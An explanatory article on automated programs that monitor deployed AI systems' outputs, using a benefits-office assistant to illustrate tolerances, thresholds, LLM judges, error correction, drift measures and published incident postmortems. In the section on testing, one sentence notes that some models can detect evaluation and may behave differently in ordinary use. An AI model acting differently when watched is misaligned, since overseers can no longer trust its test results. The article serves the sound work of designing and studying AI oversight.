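# Automated oversight programs that monitor AI outputs and act when tolerances are exceeded

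## What an automated oversight program is and does

An automated oversight program is software that continuously compares the outputs of a deployed AI system, called the operational system, with a set standard, and raises an alert or intervenes when they deviate too far. The operational system may be a chatbot that answers customers' questions, a model that checks head scans for bleeding, or an AI agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions such as running code or using websites.

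The argument for monitoring AI systems in use is that testing them beforehand has limits. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and that an AI system can respond differently to the same input at different times. Yet monitoring is often lacking, at least in medicine. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive".

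### The four-step loop

An automated oversight program repeatedly observes the outputs of the operational system and compares them with a standard. When the deviation exceeds a tolerance, the program alerts someone or intervenes.

Suppose a public benefits office uses an AI assistant to answer claimants' questions about eligibility, payments and deadlines. The firm that developed the assistant is its provider, and the office is its deployer. The assistant gives 100,000 answers a day. The office declares that no more than 1% of them, or 1,000 a day, may be materially wrong, meaning that the error could cost a claimant money or make her miss a deadline. That 1% is the tolerance, the amount of deviation or the rate of bad outputs that the office has declared acceptable. Staff cannot find the materially wrong answers by reading everything, because at two minutes an answer, that would take more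 than 400 people working eight-hour days.

The program copies each question and answer into a log and computes a signal, which is a number derived from the outputs. The signal can come from a classifier, a model that scores an input or output for a property such as harmfulness or error. The office's classifier checks each answer against the standard, which here is the current benefit rules, and the day's signal is the share of answers it scores as materially wrong. The threshold is the value of the signal at which the program acts, and it can differ from the tolerance. Because the classifier makes mistakes, the office might set the threshold at 0.8% to keep the true rate under 1%. When the signal crosses the threshold, the program either sends an alert, which is a message to a person or another program, or intervenes. An intervention is any action that changes what the operational system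 does, from blocking one answer to shutting the assistant down.

The program can also act on individual answers. If the classifier scores an answer about a disability payment as almost certainly wrong, the program can withhold it from the claimant, regardless of the day's total.

Such a program can err by acting too often or too seldom. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs, or of normal periods, that trigger an alert. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable outputs, or of real breaches, that trigger none. If 1,000 of the day's answers are materially wrong and the classifier passes 200 of them, its miss rate is 20%. If it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 acceptable answers, its false alarm rate is 5%. How much trouble those rates cause depends on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are unacceptable (here 1%). The base rate can also change. Drift is a change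 in a system's inputs, outputs or error rate compared with a reference period, as when a new benefit brings in kinds of questions the assistant has never handled.

The guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) come close to describing this loop. They call for monitoring from deployment until the system's retirement, automated alerts with set escalation routes, and declared tolerances for false positives and false negatives, with a count of both. They also call for the operator to recalibrate thresholds on a schedule and after any major change to the system.

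In practice, each step has gaps. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops were unsure what to monitor, asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and did not know what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. The last gap may be the worst. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends linking each detected risk to a suitable response, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that detection may leave a hazard in place if nobody has usable authority to intervene. For example, an overnight alert does little for claimants if the person on duty is not authorized to switch off the assistant.

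### The 2016 proposal

The distinction between operational and oversight programs goes back to Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at George Washington University, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Their paper *Keeping AI Legal* (2016) proposed dividing AI into two categories: operational programs, which would guide machines such as driverless cars, and oversight programs, or AI Guardians, which would review the operational programs' decisions and keep them within the law. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, their article in Communications of the ACM, presented the same idea to computer scientists. It proposed that oversight programs verify that systems did not "stray unduly" from their programmers' guidelines, but otherwise leave them considerable latitude. The word "unduly" implies a tolerance, though the article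 did not quantify it.

They gave three reasons why people could not do this work unaided. First, operational programs keep learning after launch, so a driverless car that has passed its certification may later pick up speeding from the cars around it. Second, the programs are opaque. In their example, a bank is on trial for disproportionately refusing loans to African American applicants, although it had stipulated that the software must not use race or a surrogate such as a zip code. The court needs to know whether the programmers used race anyway or whether the program learned from the data to treat race as a stand-in for class, education or geography, and no expert witness can tell from the code. Third, the programs are autonomous, meaning that they respond to their surroundings without waiting for a person. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a later article by the same authors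 in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that only an automatic system could call off a weapon's mission in the split second after a child runs into the target area.

Some of these reasons apply less well now than others. Many language models do not learn between releases, so the description of a program that changes itself on the road fits them poorly. Their behaviour still shifts because vendors release new versions and users bring new inputs, both of which Rao and colleagues list among the difficulties of monitoring. Opacity is a good reason to check outputs, since a program can compare a car's speed with the limit without knowing why the car was travelling at that speed. It is a weaker reason to expect that software could establish intent. Etzioni and Etzioni wrote that operational programs keep no record of the steps behind a decision, but they did not explain how an oversight program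 would recover those steps.

They nonetheless gave the job of establishing intent to the interrogator, one of several kinds of guardian they named. After a series of drone crashes, an interrogator would work out whether the cause was sabotage, a design flaw or the drone's AI. An auditor would review decisions, for instance to see whether financial planning software steers its users towards investments in which its developers have an interest. A monitor would ride along in a driverless car, constantly checking its speed and its distance from other cars. If hackers kept breaking into a military contractor's computers, an enforcer would warn the contractor and, if the warnings were ignored, alert the contractor's clients or suspend its clearance. The monitor and the enforcer run the four-step loop on a live system, while interrogators and auditors mostly examine what has already happened. The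 paper also proposed "ethics bots", closer to advisers than to overseers, which would infer a person's moral preferences from her past conduct and guide her devices accordingly.

An article in *Communications of the ACM* says that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees. It compares guardians to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects, is quite reliable, and has a switch that a person can trip in an emergency. The comparison works for enforcing a speed limit or counting errors per day, but less well for judging the content of an answer. A breaker responds to one physical quantity, whereas a program that decides whether advice on housing support is materially wrong needs to handle the benefit rules about as well as the assistant does. *Keeping AI Legal*, by the same authors, seems to recognize this difficulty,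 since it says guardians would have to become smarter as operational programs improved. The authors had no new answer to who would guard the guardians, beyond an off-switch for people.

They also expected guardians to be less likely than human inspectors to violate privacy, because programs have no interests of their own, and to need a tiny fraction of the time and resources. Practitioners at NIST's workshops were less optimistic. Rao and colleagues quote one on the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" and another who asked how to review system logs while preserving privacy. Software can read a log far more cheaply than a person can, but the log must still be created and kept, and a store of 100,000 claimants' questions a day is a privacy risk whether a person or a program reads it.

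### Older roots

The loop is much older than AI. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist and statistician at Bell Labs, devised the control chart for factories. A worker plots a measurement of the product over time between an upper and a lower limit, typically three standard deviations from the centre line, and looks for a cause when a point falls outside them. Software firms later automated this kind of monitoring. By 2008, according to Rao and colleagues, the field was settling on DevOps, which builds automated testing and monitoring into development, and MLOps followed for machine learning. Machine-learning systems need an extra check because, as Baier and Dragiev explain in *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, the quality of their predictions is assured only while live data follow a distribution similar to that of the training data. Their scheme compares the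 two distributions. In a 2015 paper summarised by Packt Hub, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called live monitoring with automated response critical to long-term reliability, and suggested starting with three things: bias in the predictions, limits on the system's actions, and the upstream sources of its data. Breck, Cai and colleagues, also at Google, drew on experience with a wide range of machine-learning systems to list 28 tests and monitoring needs. Checking a paragraph of benefits advice is harder than checking a bolt with a gauge, and Rao and colleagues caution that tools from this tradition cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require.

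### NIST's definition and six categories

Rao and colleagues define post-deployment monitoring broadly. "Post-deployment" is the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement, continuous or not, and includes tracking, evaluation and the gathering of information. They limit the scope to the system and the components that interact with it directly, which leaves out such things as economic trends. On this definition a yearly survey of how claimants rate the assistant counts as monitoring, although it has no threshold and sets nothing in motion. An automated oversight program is a narrower thing, since it needs a standard, a threshold and an action. (Product law has its own term, post-market monitoring, for a provider's duty to track how a product performs after sale or first use.)

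The report sorts monitoring into six categories, which NIST developed from three practitioner workshops and a literature review. The table applies them to the benefits office.

| Category | Question that it addresses | Example at the benefits office | Does it concern outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of answers that are materially wrong | Yes, directly |
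| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Outages and response times | No |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether claimants can follow the answers | Partly, through the quality of the answers |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract another claimant's data | Partly: attacks arrive as inputs, leaks appear in answers |
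| Compliance | Does the system adhere to regulations and directives? | Whether refusals mention the right to appeal | Partly, where a rule governs what the assistant tells people |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether fewer eligible people claim | No, the effects lie outside the system |

The office's 1% tolerance belongs under functionality. The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and an answer that leaks personal data could reasonably go under security or compliance. The categories are based on workshop remarks and excerpts from 87 papers, so they reflect what practitioners and researchers discuss and are not evidence that any given method of monitoring works. The participants also did not settle who should do the monitoring.

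### Testing, audits and human oversight

Unlike testing before release, monitoring measures how the assistant performs in live use. Before launch, the office might ask the assistant 2,000 sample questions and find 12 materially wrong answers, a rate of 0.6%. That figure describes only those questions on that day. If the rules on housing support change in April, the assistant may keep quoting the March rules while its test score stays the same. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, which, as Rao and colleagues note, raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. The test still gives the office a first baseline for the live error rate.

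The line between monitoring and an audit is less settled. One workshop participant asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list it as an open question. A workable answer is that an audit reviews past records at intervals, is often done by outsiders, and can examine the whole arrangement, including whether staff answered their alerts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the task of auditing as making it possible to reconstruct and examine decisions and incidents. An audit cannot catch problems quickly. If the assistant's error rate rose to 3% the day after an annual audit, claimants would receive about 1.1 million materially wrong answers before the next one.

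*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and that requires one or more people to monitor the system and intervene. Software is optional support in this framework, such as an automated warning system that alerts overseers when key measures go out of bounds. In the paper's hospital example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans, oversight software flags possible misdiagnoses, and a senior radiologist reviews the diagnoses. Similarly, the program at the benefits office may flag a hundred answers about one payment, and a caseworker decides whether the assistant has misread the rule. Gaube and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems, so software alone cannot meet that requirement.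 Adding a person doesn't guarantee effective oversight either, and they warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which aims to prevent failures before or during operation, from oversight, which detects and remedies them or works at the level of policy. Anomaly detection that alerts a person is oversight, and it can prevent failures only if that person has a control to use. A filter that blocks wrong answers immediately looks more like control. An automated oversight program, as defined here by its loop, can do either. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the label depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, one can describe an automated factory line with human quality control as production plus a separate overseer or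 as a single system that includes a person.

Suppose the benefits office's assistant drafts 2,000 materially wrong answers in a day and a filter stops 1,500 of them. The error rate is 2% among the answers drafted but about 0.5% among those claimants receive. Only the first rate exceeds the office's 1% tolerance, so the office has to decide in advance which rate the tolerance applies to.

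## What the program measures

The benefits office cannot directly observe what share of the assistant's answers are materially wrong, so the program has to estimate it from something it can compute every day. It could use true outcomes, human review of a sample, an automatic judge, a statistical comparison with an earlier period, or complaints from claimants. These signals differ in cost and speed, and each misses a different kind of error.

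### True outcomes

The most trustworthy signal is the eventual outcome. Suppose the assistant tells a claimant that she qualifies for housing support, and the office later refuses her application on the same facts. The program can match the answer in its log to the decision and count an error without anyone judging the text. But if a decision takes six weeks, the assistant gives another 4.2 million answers before the program can check today's.

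The outcome record is also incomplete. If the assistant wrongly tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify, she will probably never apply, and no decision will contradict the answer. These errors may well do the most harm, but few of them appear in the record. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that true outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running, so drift has to serve as a proxy.

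### Human review of a sample

Caseworkers can instead read a random sample of answers. If they review n answers and find an error rate p, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 answers and 10 errors, p is 1% and the margin is about 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 0.4% and 1.6%. At two minutes per answer, the review takes about 33 hours, and the office still can't tell from it whether the assistant is within its tolerance.

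The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it to 0.3 points takes 4,000 answers. A margin of 0.1 points takes about 38,000, which would occupy nearly 160 people for a day. Even after 100 answers with no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

A sample large enough for the whole service can be far too small for part of it. If 2% of questions concern disability payments, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them. If the assistant got a tenth of those wrong, reviewers would find about two such errors among the ten or so they expect anyway. The office can sample risky topics more heavily and reweight the results, but it has to know in advance which topics are risky. It also has to report the margin of error along with the rate, which seems to be uncommon. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who described the recording of uncertainty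 in monitoring as "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

### Automatic judges

A judge is a kind of classifier, a language model that scores another system's answers against written instructions, called a rubric. It can read all 100,000 answers a day, which almost eliminates sampling error, but more data does not reduce the judge's own error.

A judge can miss whole categories of defect if its rubric doesn't cover them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared automated quality checks with exhaustive human review of test conversations for an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, the checks had caught two of the nine recurring defects that reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, the pass/fail gate failed none, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

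In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the order confirmation or the contents of the cart, but the rubric only had scores for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The zero therefore reflects how the firm had connected its software more than what a language model can detect. This is also one firm's study of its own agent, using conversations that a test program generated.

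Its second finding, that the checks did worst on defects visible only when several turns of a conversation are read together, probably generalises better. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in her cart, realises that she is allergic to dairy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that scores only the tone of the last reply would miss the problem. At the benefits office, a claimant might mention in her first message that she lives with a partner, but the fifth answer might give the correct rate for a single person.

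### Correcting an imperfect judge

If the office knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the rate that the judge reports. Two numbers describe the judge. Sensitivity is the share of materially wrong answers that it flags, or one minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes, or one minus the false alarm rate. The flagged answers consist of wrong ones that the judge caught and acceptable ones that it flagged by mistake:

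flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the office improves its classifier to a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and the classifier flags 3% of the day's answers. The true error rate is then 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%, which is less than half the flagged rate. Of the 3,000 flagged answers, roughly 1,970 are acceptable and 1,030 are wrong, and the classifier misses another 260 wrong answers.

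Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out the direction of this bias in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They count correct answers where the office counts wrong ones, but the algebra is the same. A judge overstates how often a rare property occurs and understates how often a common one does. For the office's classifier, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of about 9%, so any office with a tolerance of 1% should expect its raw figure to be too high.

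The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. When errors are rare, a small change in specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the true specificity of the office's judge were 0.97 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would be zero, and at 0.99 it would be 2.5%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. With specificity estimated from 1,000 acceptable answers, the margin is about 1.1 percentage points, even if the judge reads an unlimited number of answers. That is wider than the 0.6-point margin caseworkers would get by reading 1,000 random answers and ignoring the judge.

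The judge still has two advantages. One calibration set can serve for many days, while a human sample describes only the day it came from. The judge is also better at detecting a change in the rate than at measuring the rate itself, because an error in its estimated specificity affects both days' estimates about equally. If the flagged rate rises from 3% to 4.6%, the true rate has risen by about two points, whether it started at 0.5% or 1.5%. To get more from a limited number of labels, Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten answers of each type as a pilot, then labeling more of whichever type contributes more uncertainty. For the office, nearly all the labels should go to acceptable answers.

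The formula can also fail. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a judge that does little better than guessing. The correction can also produce impossible rates when there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. On one dataset, the estimate of specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. If a gate flags nothing, like the one in *Catching One in Five*, its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is one, so the formula divides zero by zero.

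The office would also have to assume that the judge errs as often on live answers as on the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, measured a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94, and applied these rates to 65,704 pairs of review comments. The calibration set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments. The study calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested". The office would make the same assumption whenever a new benefit brought in new questions.

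Another method uses the human labels directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, start from the error rate reported by the judge on many unreviewed answers and add the average difference between true and judged labels on a few reviewed ones. Suppose the judge flags 3% of the unreviewed answers. If it flagged 3.2% of the reviewed answers and caseworkers flagged only 1.4%, it overcounted by 1.8 percentage points, so the estimate is 3 − 1.8, or 1.2%. In one experiment they monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled questions. The model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, a modest gain over true labels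 alone, which did so at around step 530. Stronger judges shortened the delay further. In a separate experiment with images, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm, which suggests that even a small amount of human review is worthwhile.

None of these corrections improves the verdict on any single answer. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 mistakes, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other. These partly cancelled, so the overall rate was off by only four points. That error is acceptable in a daily total, but a program that used the judge to block individual answers would make all 24 mistakes. The study also reports that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict to the human labeller, which tends to bias the human label towards that verdict. Caseworkers who build a calibration set should not see the judge's verdicts.

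### Distance from a reference period

The cheapest signal needs no verdicts on answers. The program sorts inputs or outputs into bins and compares the share in each bin today with the share in a reference period. A common summary of the difference is the population stability index (PSI), a sum over the bins:

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Here "expected" is a bin's share in the reference period, "actual" is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that in January 50% of claimants' questions were about eligibility, 30% payments and 20% deadlines, and that in April the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Eligibility contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8), or about 0.022. Payments contribute nothing, and deadlines contribute 0.10 × ln(1.5), or about 0.041, so the index is about 0.06. Both factors in a term have the same sign, so movements in opposite directions can't cancel.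 Chance alone will push the index above zero, particularly in small samples.

The index measures how much the mix of questions has changed, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. Suppose the assistant's error rate is 0.5% on eligibility, 1% on payments and 2% on deadlines. The overall rate was then 0.95% in January, and the new mix raises it to 1.1%, which is above the tolerance. If the error rates are instead 1.2%, 0.9% and 0.4%, the January rate is again 0.95%, but the same shift in questions, with the same PSI of 0.06, lowers it to 0.87%.

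The distance from a reference period can also stay at zero while the service fails. If the assistant keeps quoting outdated housing rules in reply to the same mix of questions, neither the inputs nor the outputs change. This is called concept drift, a change in the relationship between a system's inputs and the correct outputs. The distance is useful mainly for deciding when to look more closely. The office can use it to notice that claimants have started asking about something new, and caseworkers can then sample those answers.

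### What monitoring covers in practice

The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) covers 94 sources, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. It divides a machine-learning system into five layers: data preparation, the model's path from input to output, the steps an agent takes, the servers, and the application in which people use the results. Most monitoring focuses on the model's path from input to output. No source covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. A program that monitors only one layer may detect a fault without showing where it came from.

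The sources most often monitor operational performance (such as response time and cost), drift in inputs, safety, and drift in outputs. Concept drift comes last, with two sources. This gap matters for the benefits office, because a change in the rules is the most predictable way for its assistant to go wrong. The gap is understandable, since detecting concept drift requires true outcomes or informed review, and the more commonly monitored properties do not.

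The sources favour statistical tests and distance measures like the PSI for conventional models that classify or predict, and language-model judges alongside simple threshold checks for generative systems. Detection and alerts mostly run automatically, while people still choose the metrics and investigate causes.

There is little evidence about how well these approaches work. In a review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources presented an approach or a tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had offline or controlled tests, and nine had an evaluation in live production. Many of the review's sources are vendors' pages, so it is a better guide to what monitoring products offer than to how firms use them.

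### Complaints, and two cases at Anthropic

Users sometimes notice a fault before any other signal shows it. Complaints take little effort to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. But they are a biased sample, because some faults are easier for users to notice than others. A programmer knows when code doesn't run, whereas a claimant who receives a fluent, wrong answer about a deadline has no reason to complain until she misses it. The number of complaints also varies with publicity and with how easy it is to complain.

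Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which complaints were more informative than measurements. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults intermittently degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. The first began on August 5, when some requests for the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to traffic distribution on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The other two faults came from changes on August 25 and 26. One change occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next word from consideration.

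Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations had not shown the degradation. According to Anthropic, this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the final result can give the same score despite them. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports looked like random inconsistency.

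Sampling error makes the lack of early alerts less surprising. The fault sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong kind of server. If half of those requests had produced a bad answer, the overall error rate would have risen by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for a 1,000-answer sample. A separate error rate for each group of servers might have exposed the fault much sooner. The share of requests also understates the effect on users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the firm's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

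Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters and planned tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing their privacy.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode months later, in March and April 2026, and traces complaints to three deliberate product changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. On March 26 it tried to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. The last problem ended on April 20.

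Again, neither the firm's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version, run broad evaluations for every change to the product's standing instructions, and release risky changes gradually. The underlying model service was unaffected this time, so continuously evaluating that service alone would not have caught faults in the product built on it. These are one firm's accounts of its own failures, and firms that publish nothing may have done better or worse.

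InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but her method is still useful. A ratio of reading to editing needs no human labels, and it measures how the agent works, so it can change even when the final answer still passes a test. Like the PSI, it shows a change but not whether the change did harm.

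### Detailed logs and users' privacy

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis in 2025. Anthropic's internal controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The controls worked as intended, but they kept engineers from examining many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. The benefits office would face a more severe conflict between privacy and diagnosis, since its claimants write about illness, debt and who lives with them.

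Rao and colleagues cite a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" described in work on Clio, a monitoring tool that summarises how people use an AI system. Removing names does not resolve this trade-off. They also cite a warning about AI agents that timestamps and activity details can help an outsider identify a user even if the record's identifier reveals nothing. At the office, a question about one rare condition, sent from a small town on a known date, might be enough to identify the sender.

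Aggregation partly protects claimants' privacy. The program can score each conversation, add the result to a count by topic and day, and show staff only the counts, leaving out any group small enough that it might identify someone. Staff could then see that errors about disability payments had doubled since Tuesday, but not which rule the assistant had misread. They might also miss a fault that affected only a few claimants, because the counts would leave out such a small group. The judge still needs the full text of each conversation to score it, so aggregation protects claimants from curious staff more than from data collection.

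Deleting the text after scoring would protect claimants further, but the office could not rescore old answers with a better judge or give a caseworker the ones that went wrong. It could still correct the old totals if it later found that its judge had a specificity of 0.97 and not 0.98. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small random sample of full conversations for a limited time, restrict it to trained reviewers, and let claimants attach their own conversation when they complain. The random sample provides the human labels needed to correct for the judge's errors, and the office can keep only counts for everything else.

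## Setting the tolerance and the threshold

The benefits office tolerates a 1% rate of materially wrong answers. It could have taken that figure from a law or standard, from the assistant's performance when the office validated it, from weighing costs, or from how much risk its managers say they will accept. These sources may well give different figures. The office must then choose a threshold that keeps the assistant within the tolerance.

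### A number in a law or standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard for chatbots and other generative AI (GB/T 45654-2025), requires that at least 90% of the content a model generates contain none of 31 listed risks. The risks include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breaches of privacy and, in fields such as medical information, grossly inaccurate content. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and a May 2026 English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology presents this version as final.

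To measure the pass rate, an assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, puts them to the model and has people judge the answers. Another check, also on at least 1,000 questions, uses keywords or classifiers, and the pass rate must be at least 90% in both. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern "socialist core values" or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The provider must update the bank at least once a month.

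The standard also has figures for refusals. The provider builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and the assessor draws at least 300 from each. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions that call for refusal and at most 5% of those that don't, which limits misses and false alarms to 5% each. Without the limit on false alarms, a provider could pass with a model that refused everything. The refusal rates appear only in an appendix marked "for reference", whereas the 90% pass rate is in the body of the standard.

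A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a model whose true pass rate was exactly 90% would fail about half the time. The assessment method does not account for this.

The numbers do not carry over directly to a program that monitors live traffic. The question bank concentrates on risky subjects, so a model will probably do worse on it than in ordinary use. The 90% also applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, so it does not measure the answers users receive. If the benefits office adopted it as a tolerance for live answers, it would accept 10,000 bad ones a day. For live use, the standard mostly imposes duties without figures. For example, providers must announce that they will act, such as by suspending service, once a user's illegal inputs in one day reach "a certain number", which each provider chooses. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*,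 a Chinese-language review of the year's rules, a separate emergency guide does set figures for live use, and calls for an immediate report if serious incidents occur five times in 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users.

The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, notes that such standards become obligatory in practice when regulators refer to them, and this one is meant to support the filing and registration of AI services. The translators are unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese AI firms and how quickly they release models.

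### Performance at validation

The office can also base its tolerance on the assistant's test results. The assistant's error rate of 0.6% on the 2,000 sample questions has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.9%. The office might set its tolerance at 0.9%, on the grounds that a higher live rate would mean the assistant no longer performs as it did when the office approved it. *Statement 37*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, allows this kind of trigger. It advises agencies to define thresholds, "out-of-pattern behaviour" and other triggers for each level of alert, such as major, minor or warning. The office could send a warning at 0.9% and a major alert at 1%.

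The weakness of this approach is that the system's past performance may not have been good enough. If the assistant had got 5% of the sample questions wrong, a tolerance of 5% would only stop it getting worse. Small losses can also accumulate if the office resets the baseline with every release. If it allows each new version to be up to 0.3 percentage points worse than the last, five updates that each add 0.2 points would raise the error rate from 0.6% to 1.6% without exceeding the tolerance.

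A single validated figure may also hide poor results in one area. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, argues that a system can look acceptable on one measure of fairness or performance while its results for some groups remain unstable. Alsayed works at an AI assurance firm and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the benefits office's figures support it. Disability payments make up 2% of questions, so getting a tenth of them wrong adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. To notice those errors, the office would need a separate tolerance for disability questions.

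### Weighing the costs

NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice. Suppose an acceptable answer saves the office $2 of staff time, while a materially wrong one does $198 of damage, mostly to the claimant. At an error rate of r, the average answer is worth 2(1 − r) − 198r dollars, which falls to zero when r is 2/200, or 1%. On these figures, the assistant stops being worth having at a 1% error rate, so the office should probably want a tolerance well below that.

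Similar reasoning gives a threshold for individual answers. Let p be the probability that an answer is harmful. If the program withholds the answer, it makes a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If it lets the answer through, it makes a miss with probability p. Withholding has the lower expected cost when

p × cost of miss > (1 − p) × cost of false alarm

and solving for p gives the rule:

p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

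If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. The program should then withhold an answer that has a 2% chance of being harmful, even though it is almost certainly fine. The threshold depends only on this ratio. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, 0.1%.

The rule assumes that withholding an answer prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, perhaps because some claimants get the same bad advice elsewhere, the threshold rises to about 2%. The rule also assumes that the thousandth false alarm of the day is no worse than the first, which is untrue once there are more alerts than reviewers can read. Finally, p has to be an accurate probability, meaning that about one in a hundred of the answers the classifier scores at 1% should be harmful. Many classifiers don't meet that condition.

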